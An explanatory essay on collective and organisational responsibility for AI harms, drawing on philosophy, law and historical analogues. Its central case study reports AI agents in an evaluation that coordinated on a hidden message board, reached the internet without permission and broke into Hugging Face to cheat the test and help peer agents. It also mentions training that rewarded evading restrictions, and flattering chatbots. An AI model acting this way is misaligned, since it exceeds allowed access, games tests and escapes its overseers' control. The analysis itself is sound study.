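# Collective responsibility for AI risks: norms, institutions and lessons from earlier technologies

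## Technologies that enlarge human power and harms with many causes

Collective responsibility for AI risks is about who must do what when a powerful technology can hurt people without any single actor intending it. The problem is older than computers. Each driver who used leaded petrol added a little lead to the air that everyone breathed, and hardly any of them meant harm. Societies have dealt with such problems through professional norms, technical standards, regulators, liability law, reporting duties and treaties, some of which worked and some of which failed for decades. Governments and companies are now trying most of them on AI.

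### Technology as an amplifier

An *amplifying technology* multiplies the effect that one person or organisation can have, for good or harm. *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011) used the idea to explain why information technology helped some development projects and did nothing for others. Toyama argues that technology multiplies human intent and capacity, whereas enthusiasts tend to assume that it adds something of its own.

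The difference between technology that adds to an institution's ability and technology that multiplies it matters most when the institution is weak. For illustration, three health ministries, one competent, one barely functioning and one corrupt, might score 10, 0 and −5 for what they do for the public. Software that added 3 would improve all of them, but software that multiplied by 3 would raise the competent ministry to 30, leave the barely functioning one at 0 and lower the corrupt one to −15. Toyama cites Mark Warschauer's research on schools, where computers helped if the teaching was already strong but did nothing, or some damage, if the school was struggling with the basics.

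Equal access would not close such gaps. Toyama suggests that if a university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village each had the same internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity, the researcher would raise far more, because the computer does not provide education or contacts. People also differ in what they want to do with the technology.

Toyama applies the same reasoning to guns. Violence needs someone who intends it, as the gun lobby insists, but guns also magnify hurtful intent that would otherwise stay muted. If both points are right, the person who pulls the trigger remains responsible, and whoever supplied the gun may also bear some responsibility. The argument applies less well to by-products. A car increases how far its owner can travel, but it also produces fumes that nobody intended. The definition above is therefore based on effects rather than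 aims.

Toyama's description of a tool that multiplies human capacity "in the direction of human intent" fits AI agents even less well. These are AI systems that receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their makers, investigated that August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI supplied the capacity and intended to run a test, but the agents chose to break in, so the capacity was not used in the direction OpenAI intended.

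The company, rather than the agents, is still the responsible party. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts the Hugging Face incident among the triggers of that autumn's alarm about AI, and argues that talk of autonomous, superintelligent entities misdirects public concern. The warning is fair at least in that a story about rogue machines can easily leave out whoever deployed them.

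### Harm without a single culprit

When a lorry's brakes fail and it hits a wall, an inspector can examine the brakes, the owner's service records and the driver. With *diffuse harm*, a particular injury is hard to trace to a particular act because there are many contributors, many victims or a long delay between the act and the injury.

When many people contribute to a harm, each can say, often truthfully, that the outcome would have been much the same without their share. When there are many victims, each may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, even if the total loss is enormous. If an illness takes a long time to appear, evidence is lost and the company may have closed by then. The result can be what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which a group can reasonably be held responsible but none of its members can.

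AI produces both kinds of harm. Investigators could trace the Hugging Face break-in to one company, regardless of how many agents took part. The effects of chatbots on their users are harder to trace, because several companies make such products and a troubled user may already have had other problems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mentions AI companions and "AI psychosis", both of which surprised most observers. It links AI psychosis to models' tendency to flatter users.

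"Responsible" also has two meanings that people often confuse. *Backward-looking responsibility* means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for something that has happened, while *forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to see that something does or does not happen. Suppose a visitor falls in the dark on a shared staircase because the bulb has gone. Someone who smashed the bulb, or knew it was out and did nothing, may have backward-looking responsibility for the fall. A caretaker hired the next morning has a forward-looking responsibility to replace the bulb before another visitor arrives, but is not to blame for the fall. If the building never had a caretaker and each tenant assumed that somebody else would replace the bulb, there may be nobody to blame either. Diffuse harms often happen this way, so much of the practical work is giving someone the duty to prevent them beforehand.

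### Who does what in the AI supply chain

Several parties could take on such jobs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes OpenAI engineers working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised recommendations for applying pesticide. A computing provider runs the data centres used to train and run the model behind such a product. The *developer*, here OpenAI, trains the model. The *deployer*, here John Deere, builds it into a product or service, which the *user*, here the farmer, operates. The affected public includes people who live downstream of the field and never agreed to any of this. Government sets the rules for pesticides and for AI, and is also a large customer for AI. If bad advice leads to harm to the river, every party except the people downstream had some chance to prevent it, and each can point to another that had a better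 chance.

In practice, one company may hold several of these positions in the chain, and a developer that releases its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download no longer knows who deploys it. Hardware is easier to monitor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that several scholars therefore want to govern AI through advanced chips, which are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain.

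### What to ask of earlier technologies

Five questions make it possible to set one historical case beside another, and beside AI.

1. How many contributors were there? An inspector can visit ten factories but not ten million drivers. AI has both ends of this range, with a few companies training the most capable models and anyone with a telephone able to use them.
2. How traceable was the harm? Victims of an injury that has only one known cause can go to court. Victims of something that slightly raises the odds of a common disease mostly cannot.
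3. Who held the evidence? *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recalls how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding policy, though it does not suggest that AI companies share their motives. Control of evidence is a live issue for AI all the same. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.
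4. Did a safer substitute exist? People give up a dangerous product more readily when something else does the same job, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.
5. What happened to those who refused to join? Holdouts sometimes prosper and sometimes pay. When the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, software firms in countries without such rules took market share from American ones. The Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, against his country's regulations and his profession's warnings, went to prison for three years.

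The last two examples come from Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND that compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer scores the four on the characteristics that seem to matter most for controlling them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering (as of 1975) |
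|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Decreasingly | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The bottom row explains much of the difference in how well controls worked. Governments could monitor uranium, weapons tests and missiles. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Encryption, by contrast, is mostly mathematics and software. American export controls probably slowed its spread, but determined users obtained it anyway, and the weakened "export-grade" versions that the rules encouraged left security holes that lasted for decades.

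Vermeer's advice for AI depends on how the technology develops. If dangerous AI stays expensive and depends on hardware that governments can monitor, policymakers can learn from nuclear governance. If AI poses minimal risks, the internet is the better model, with government paying for early research and leaving the standards to engineers. If AI becomes both cheap and dangerous, Vermeer leans towards the genetic-engineering model of shared norms among researchers and trusted scientific bodies, and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

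Vermeer picked the four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance, and partly because they differ from one another. This makes the comparison useful for informing a debate, but it is not a controlled experiment and the cases are not a representative sample. Famous cases tend to be those where something dramatic happened or nearly did, while dangers that an industry fixed early and quietly are easily forgotten. Vermeer quotes the scholar Matthijs Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half" and acknowledges the difficulty of drawing lessons from such cases.

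Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, collects further objections. There was only one nuclear age, so there is no way to observe how it might have gone otherwise, and the record of it may be biased. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that fact doesn't show whether the world managed the risk well or was merely lucky. AI also differs in that it is software, advances faster, and comes mainly from private companies, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its danger.

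Hatz does not think these differences make the comparison useless, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is itself valuable. History is a more reliable guide to how an arrangement can fail than to whether a copy of it will work.

### Is there time for institutions to adapt?

All such comparisons assume that people will have time to notice AI's harms and respond, as they had with earlier technologies. Vermeer cites an old worry about this, the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology's design is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time the effects are plain, changing the technology has become difficult and expensive.

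Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that society will have time to adapt to AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect its effects, though large, to take decades. Someone has to invent a method, someone else has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to change around it. Each of these stages limits the speed of the whole process. Their later guide gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

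Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the deployment stage offers many chances to intervene, and that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would do more harm than good. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their case against drastic measures does not extend to ordinary laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

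The position has since shifted somewhat. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but now say existing institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

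Critics think the discontinuity may have begun. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. At double speed, if a law took two years to pass, the company would meanwhile make about as much progress as it would have made in four years at the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this shows AI to be continuous with what came before.

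The most widely cited measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Analysts disagree about how well METR's time horizons apply to ordinary work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time (how long horizons take to double) changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of about two. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal OpenAI and Google figures on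 real research work, and found that the extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 and 41 times too long.

Even a perfect measure would not settle the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects however fast capabilities grow. Their position is more vulnerable on misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Their remedies include paying people to report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic biology materials. These require many public bodies to act together, which they admit the American federal government does badly. Slow adoption may well give institutions years to deal with lost jobs, but it does not give a hospital with old software the same time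 to prepare for an attack.

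## Why no one may be answerable when many contribute

In a 1980 article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson stated the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that working out who is morally responsible for the results is "difficult even in principle". In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees distinguish two problems in his statement. In a *responsibility void*, people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is *fragmented*, some people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome.

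Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later narrowed the problem to cases where a group is responsible but no individual in it is. A review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this definition. Thompson's wording allows for cases where a responsible person exists but is hard to find. Under the later definition no such person exists, so a better investigation would not help.

Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish five senses of responsibility, and a group can have a gap in one sense but not in another. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking, while obligation and the virtue of taking on obligations unprompted are forward-looking. For example, if a factory's owner pays for every accident, there is no gap in liability, though there may be nobody to blame. The group can be an organisation, but it can also be a set of people with no common aim, provided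 that others could reasonably expect them to get together and prevent the harm.

Philosophers usually require five things before they blame a person for a harm, and each can be missing for everyone at once.

- The person must have the *capacity* to plan and to tell right from wrong. This rarely fails all round, but it can if a machine took the decisive step and no person did.
- The person's conduct must be among the *causes* of the harm. This can fail when every contribution is small or replaceable.
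- The person must have had *knowledge* of what might happen, or a duty to find out. One engineer may know that a valve sticks and another that the tank is too full, while nobody knows both.
- The person must have had the *freedom* to act otherwise. A clerk follows a manager's orders, the manager follows a budget, and the board that set the budget points to its competitors.
- The person must have done something *wrong*. Every factory on a river may keep within its permit while the permits together allow too much.

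Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks such excuses succeed less often than officials suppose. An oil executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular safety step, if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when a company rewards people for finishing fast. When officials say "I had no choice", it is usually true only that they did not choose the range of options. Regulators may have had to allow drilling in deep water, but they could have required the companies to spend more on safety to match the risk.

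Thompson concedes that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can be far greater than the combined faults of everyone involved.

Sometimes no one is responsible for an outcome, however closely we examine what each person did. Braham and van Hees imagine two friends who have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Each is responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because the other choice was no more likely to succeed.

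Their main result is a proof that, in a large class of situations, a group decision procedure that lets no single person dictate the outcome can avoid voids only by allowing fragmentation. A void is an outcome for which no one is responsible, and fragmentation means that the people responsible are not all responsible for the same things. They illustrate fragmentation with a university committee choosing between Ben and Alice, who work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied three ways and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped to produce the tie, and is therefore partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

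### Five firms and a river

Suppose that five firms each release 20 units of a pollutant into a river, for a total of 100, and that fish begin to die once the total goes above 60. Each firm can truthfully say that the fish would have died even if it had released nothing, because the other four would still have released 80 units.

The ordinary test of causation, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, is whether the harm would have happened without the act. By that test none of the five firms killed the fish, even though nobody else polluted the river. Thompson calls the firms' plea the excuse from alternative cause: if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. Each firm can make this plea by citing the others, so if the plea is accepted, no firm is answerable. Yet the harm was avoidable, because if any two firms had stopped, the total would have been 60 and the fish would have lived.

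Thompson's fix is to count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. This works well for two assassins whose bullets strike at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. It works less well for the river, because no single firm's 20 units are sufficient to cause the harm, so there is no other sufficient act to exclude.

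Braham and van Hees use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. Any four of the firms together release 80 units, which kills fish, while any three release 60, which does not. Every firm belongs to at least one such group of four, so each is a cause.

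However, the NESS test counts even very small contributors as causes. Suppose that a household also tips one unit into the river. Three firms and the household together release 61 units, which is enough to cause the harm, while the three firms alone release 60, which is not. The household is therefore a cause, just like a firm that released twenty times as much. To pick out the most important causes, Thompson looks at duties. An oil executive's failings may have contributed less to a disaster than the crew's did, but if the executive neglected a duty, it is fair to name those failings among the disaster's most important causes.

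Braham and van Hees hold that a person who caused a harm is responsible for it only if they also had a reasonable alternative. The alternative must be another course of action, but it need not have prevented the harm. No firm could have saved the fish by itself, but each could have avoided any part in killing them by releasing nothing. A firm that could stop polluting only by closing down has a better excuse than one that merely says its share made no difference.

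### A gap in responsibility, or too much of it

Many scholars think that AI makes it even harder to find anyone responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, sets out their argument before rejecting it. Moral responsibility requires control and foresight, but the AI systems that perform best, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to control and understand. When such a system harms someone, perhaps nobody had enough of either, in which case nobody is morally responsible. This is called a *responsibility gap*. Unlike the problem of many hands, it could arise with only one person involved.

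Kiener argues that AI produces the opposite, an abundance of responsibility. The argument runs as follows.

1. Responsibility is answerability. A person is answerable for something if others can sensibly ask for the reasons behind it, and those who suffered harm may have a right to the answer. Being answerable is different from being to blame.
2. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. They need not have been at fault.
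3. Contributing to a harm along with others counts as causing it.
4. When AI harms someone, many people have usually contributed.
5. Everyone who develops or uses AI has a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it, and most have further obligations that come with their jobs.
6. Therefore many people are answerable when AI harms someone.

The second premise is the controversial one, and Kiener defends it with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. Still, anyone who drives has an obligation to prevent accidents, and he caused one. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, people would rightly be appalled. The child's parents can demand that he explain himself, even if all he can say is that he did his best and could not have stopped it.

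Kiener explains this duty with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason someone fails to act on still gives them a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer prevent the accident, so part of the next best thing is to answer for it. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, but not as a conclusive argument.

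If an AI system replaces the driver, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the lorry's user all have a part in how the lorry drives. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving vehicle runs Carol's software, which speeds up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the vehicle's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. Neither would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable, and the involvement of one does not excuse the other. But the designer of a faulty backup system is not answerable for a crash that the system would have caused if something else had not caused it first.

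Kiener considers two patterns of shared causation, one in which each act is sufficient for the harm and one in which every act is necessary. The five firms fit neither pattern, because no firm's release was sufficient or necessary. The NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, would cover them, and the rest of the argument could stay the same.

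Kiener describes a separate dilemma that arises when many people are answerable. There are too many to question them all, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can *take* responsibility by declaring it. The declaration gives others permission to hold them answerable, so doing so is not unjust, but this works only if somebody volunteers.

The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects the second premise. He argues that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and that the driver did not endorse any reason to hit the child and has nothing to change in how he drives. One can agree that the driver should speak to the parents but think he owes them this only out of decency. Kiener's best reply is that a witness to the accident might also owe the parents kindness, but only the driver owes them an account of his own conduct.

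The fifth premise is weaker than it looks, because Kiener mostly assumes it. An engineer who designs brakes clearly has an obligation to guard against road deaths. It is much less clear that a volunteer has one because a small piece of free software they wrote ended up in the vehicle years later. If such people have no obligation, the abundance of responsibility shrinks, and if they do have one, it is so general that it gives them little guidance.

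A third objection, which Kiener raises himself, is that answerability still leaves a gap in blame. He replies that a missing kind of responsibility is a gap only if somebody needs it. Once people have a fair and workable way of making one another answer, he sees no need to look for blame as well, though blame may still be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. This reply is more persuasive about the lorry driver than about Thompson's remainder, where an inquiry finds a dozen small faults behind one enormous harm. Everyone involved can answer truthfully, and the victims still have nobody to hold responsible for the whole harm. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to, because there can be plenty of people to question and nobody who deserves blame in proportion to the damage.

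### Who could have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face?

OpenAI has published a good deal about who knew what before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes the incident a useful test of both views. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. The evaluation, ExploitGym, consists of 898 computer security problems, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board.

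There were warnings from late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using such a board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using the board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of that response did not know of the board or of its significance, although responders had already traced the 27 June alert to it.

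The agents then set up a new board and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how the companies discovered what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July.

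METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides independent evidence about the agents, based on about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that, apart from the redactions noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the evidence of what staff knew, and when, is mainly OpenAI's own account. The comparison of the parties below is subject to that limit.

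| Party | What it could know | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | That the attack was outside their task | Whether to join in |
| OpenAI staff who saw the signs in May and June | That agents were using a board and, from May, reaching the internet | Whether to pass on the warning and, for on-call staff, whether to let the evaluation continue |
| Leaders of the 5 July response | That agents had caused a security problem, but by OpenAI's account not what the board meant | The repairs |
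| OpenAI as a whole | Everything its teams had seen, if someone had put it together | Training, safeguards, monitoring and the decision to run the test |
| The makers of ExploitGym | That some problems might be impossible | The problems, but not how OpenAI ran them |
| JFrog, maker of the software service | Weaknesses in its product, once someone had found them | The design and repair of the product |
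| Hugging Face | That somebody might attack it, but not that OpenAI's agents would | Its own defences |
| Hugging Face users whose login credentials were public | That their credentials were exposed, if they checked | Whether to withdraw them |

During the attack itself, the facts fit the claim of a responsibility gap fairly well. No person directed the agents, and OpenAI did not know what they were doing. The agents come closest to having both control and foresight. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat the test and because they were inclined to help their peers. But it is doubtful whether an AI agent has the capacity that blame requires, and Hugging Face cannot recover its losses from one.

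The responsibility gap mostly closes when we consider a longer period. Thompson's standard for executives required people at OpenAI to expect only that agents which had already escaped their restrictions would do so again and might do damage, not to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The company's staff collectively knew enough to expect that, even if no one person did. OpenAI also found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions. This looks more like an ordinary case of many hands, with the knowledge scattered among several teams, than a new kind of gap that only AI could create.

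The clearest individual decision was to let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. Whether the on-call staff were at fault depends on what their colleagues had told them about what happened in May and how much authority they had to stop a test.

On Kiener's account, several parties are answerable. People at OpenAI contributed to the harm and had an obligation to contain the agents. Hugging Face is the victim, but weaknesses in its systems also contributed, and it had an obligation to protect its users, so it owes them an explanation. The makers of ExploitGym are probably not answerable. They should try to set solvable problems, but it would be a stretch to say they had to guard against another company's agents attacking a third company.

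Kiener's dilemma is easier to escape in this case than in general. He allows that it may be appropriate to first approach those who bear more responsibility. Here that is OpenAI, which trained the agents, chose the safeguards and ran the test. OpenAI also took responsibility publicly, much as Kiener recommends. But the party that answers largely decides how much to disclose. OpenAI published a 37-page report and conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response, but Forlini points out that the report omits the prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. Outsiders may need legal powers, such as the subpoena that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI that August, to get the information a company leaves out.

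Other developers will find it harder to claim ignorance. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

To deal with scattered knowledge, Thompson would give named people the job of watching how an organisation works and making or recommending changes before the next failure. At OpenAI, such a person would have had to connect the observation in May with the alert in June and the outage in July. If they had failed to, it would at least have been clear whose job it was. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that these aims conflict, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from years inside the organisation.

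### Toolmakers and the EU AI Act

Legislators can also assign duties before anything goes wrong, but those duties bind only the parties the law covers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the European Union's AI Act fits AI agents. The Act divides duties among three main groups: providers of general-purpose models, who develop the models; providers of AI systems, who build products, often on someone else's model; and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Providers of AI systems are deployers in the usual sense, but the Act reserves that word for the third group.

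Agents also depend on tools, such as a search service or a booking program, that other companies often build. Gardhouse and colleagues find that these toolmakers are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, even though the tools are central to what an agent can do and how much harm it can cause. The Act mostly leaves the toolmakers' role to be settled in contracts with the providers of high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office may draft model terms for those contracts, but nobody has to use them.

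JFrog is a supplier of roughly this kind. Its service was meant to supply software packages, but OpenAI's agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI could restrict how its agents used the service, but fixing the product was up to JFrog.

There are reasons to leave toolmakers out: a company that makes a calendar program may not know that agents use it, let alone for what, and other laws still apply to it. But the parties that do have duties under the Act may be unable to perform them. A system provider has to assess the risks of an agent that runs on another company's model and uses tools from several more, relying on what those companies disclose. If agents from different companies also deal with one another, no company can see everything that matters. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest, as a start, that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information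 that companies already supply under the Act.

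## Organisations as responsible agents and the duties of people inside them

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge, and almost 200 people died. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of Townsend Thoresen, the company that ran the ferry. But the law focused on individual guilt, and no one person's faults were nearly serious enough to match the disaster. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that the company itself should have been held responsible.

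An organisation is not responsible for a harm just because people want someone to blame. List imagines a crowd crush that nobody could have foreseen, in which neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, so nobody is responsible, however terrible the result. To show that a company is different, List applies three of the usual conditions for responsibility to groups: capacity, knowledge (or reasonable access to it) and freedom. A crowd probably meets none of them, but a *group agent*, an organisation with procedures for forming judgments and acting on them, may meet all three.

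A puzzle that List and Philip Pettit developed from an older problem about courts suggests that "the company decided" cannot be merely shorthand for what its directors decided. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took the shorthand view of groups in general.

### When a board overrules its own majority

Suppose an AI company with a three-person board has a rule to release a model only if the risk is low and the company has tested the safeguards. The directors disagree about the facts.

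| | Low risk? | Tested safeguards? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on the release, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each condition and then apply their rule, both conditions pass by two to one and the company releases the model. Under this second method, which List calls the premise-based procedure, the company holds a judgment that most of its directors reject.

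The board could vote only on the release. But if the minutes also record its view of the two conditions, they will show that the board judged the risk to be low and the safeguards to be tested, that the company releases models in such cases, and that it refused to release this one. A regulator who asked why would get no consistent answer. The directors could avoid this by never voting on the conditions, but the company would then have no agreed reason for its decision. List points to a general result that a group deciding democratically cannot always follow the majority on every one of a set of connected questions and still reach consistent judgments.

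Suppose the release goes badly. Priya supported it, but Tom and Ines can say they opposed it. If there were a third condition, for instance that the company can withdraw the model quickly, each director might doubt a different condition. All three would still pass by two to one, and the company would release a model that every director thought it should keep back. If only those who favoured a decision are responsible for it, nobody on the board would be responsible for this one. List concludes that a company's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members.

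The example shows that a company's judgment can differ from its members' judgments, but it does not clear the directors of responsibility. Each condition passed by a single vote, so Tom could have stopped the release by voting differently on the risk, and Ines by voting differently on the safeguards. Either would have had to vote against their honest opinion, which is a lot to ask, but they could also have objected to the procedure. The company can plausibly be held responsible for the release, and the directors for how the board decides.

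List's condition about knowledge matters just as much in practice. OpenAI as a whole had access to warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but it says the leaders in charge did not have them. List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to show, before they get a licence, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible.

### Objections to blaming a company

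Many philosophers think that only people can be guilty. In her survey *Collective Responsibility*, Smiley (2005, revised 2022) traces one version of this view from the sociologist Max Weber to the philosopher Matthew Baddorf. According to this version, a group has no mind of its own, so it cannot intend harm, and it feels nothing when people blame it.

List agrees that companies have no experiences, and infers that they have no rights except those that serve people's interests. But he thinks responsibility depends on judgment and control, not feeling. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals and beliefs. List argues that if a science cannot do without an assumption, we have some reason to believe it, though he admits that the economists' models are simplistic. Blaming an organisation can also be useful even if nobody feels the blame. Neta Crawford, who writes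 about armies that kill civilians, thinks of punishing an organisation as forcing it to apologise, make amends and change the rules that led its members to do harm.

List and Pettit argue that a group's control over its actions is no more mysterious than a person's. Smiley objects that this does not explain how a company controls anything beyond what its managers do. The example of the three-person board partly answers this objection, because the release resulted from a rule rather than from what most directors wanted. But where a chief executive can ignore the board, the rule controls very little, and it makes more sense to blame the chief executive than the company.

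Another objection is that collective blame is unfair to innocent members. H. D. Lewis, writing in 1948 with German war guilt in mind, called the idea "barbarous". Defenders reply that blaming an organisation is different from blaming everyone in it. The philosopher Virginia Held pointed out in 1970 that if an organised group is responsible for a failure, it does not follow that any particular member is. This distinction works better for blame than for punishment, because a fine leaves less money for shareholders and perhaps staff, many of whom will have known nothing about the offence.

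Some critics have the opposite worry, that guilty individuals will escape blame by shifting it to the company. List and the philosopher Peter French both deny that a company's guilt excuses its members. In List's account, people can be responsible for carrying out the company's decisions, for authorising them as directors, owners or even regulators, or for designing the organisation. That is right as philosophy, but prosecutors may still not pursue those people. A prosecutor with a small staff may well prefer a large settlement from the company to an uncertain case against its managers.

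### Responsibility without an organisation

Held's main subject was unorganised groups. In one example, several strangers watch one man beat another to death. None is strong enough to stop him alone, but together they could do it easily. Each can truthfully say that they could not have prevented the death. Held replies that they are responsible for failing to form a group that could act. She also thinks that this responsibility passes to each of them, because they have no decision procedure like the one that comes between an organised group's members and what the group does.

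Stanley Bates objected that people who face the same emergency and can talk to one another are not really a random collection. His objection is fair, and it suggests why Held's argument is convincing for a few people who can see the danger and one another, but much less so for the millions of drivers who used leaded petrol. Smiley adds that being able to prevent a harm together is not enough to make a group responsible, because others must also have been entitled to expect the group to prevent it, given everything else it had to do.

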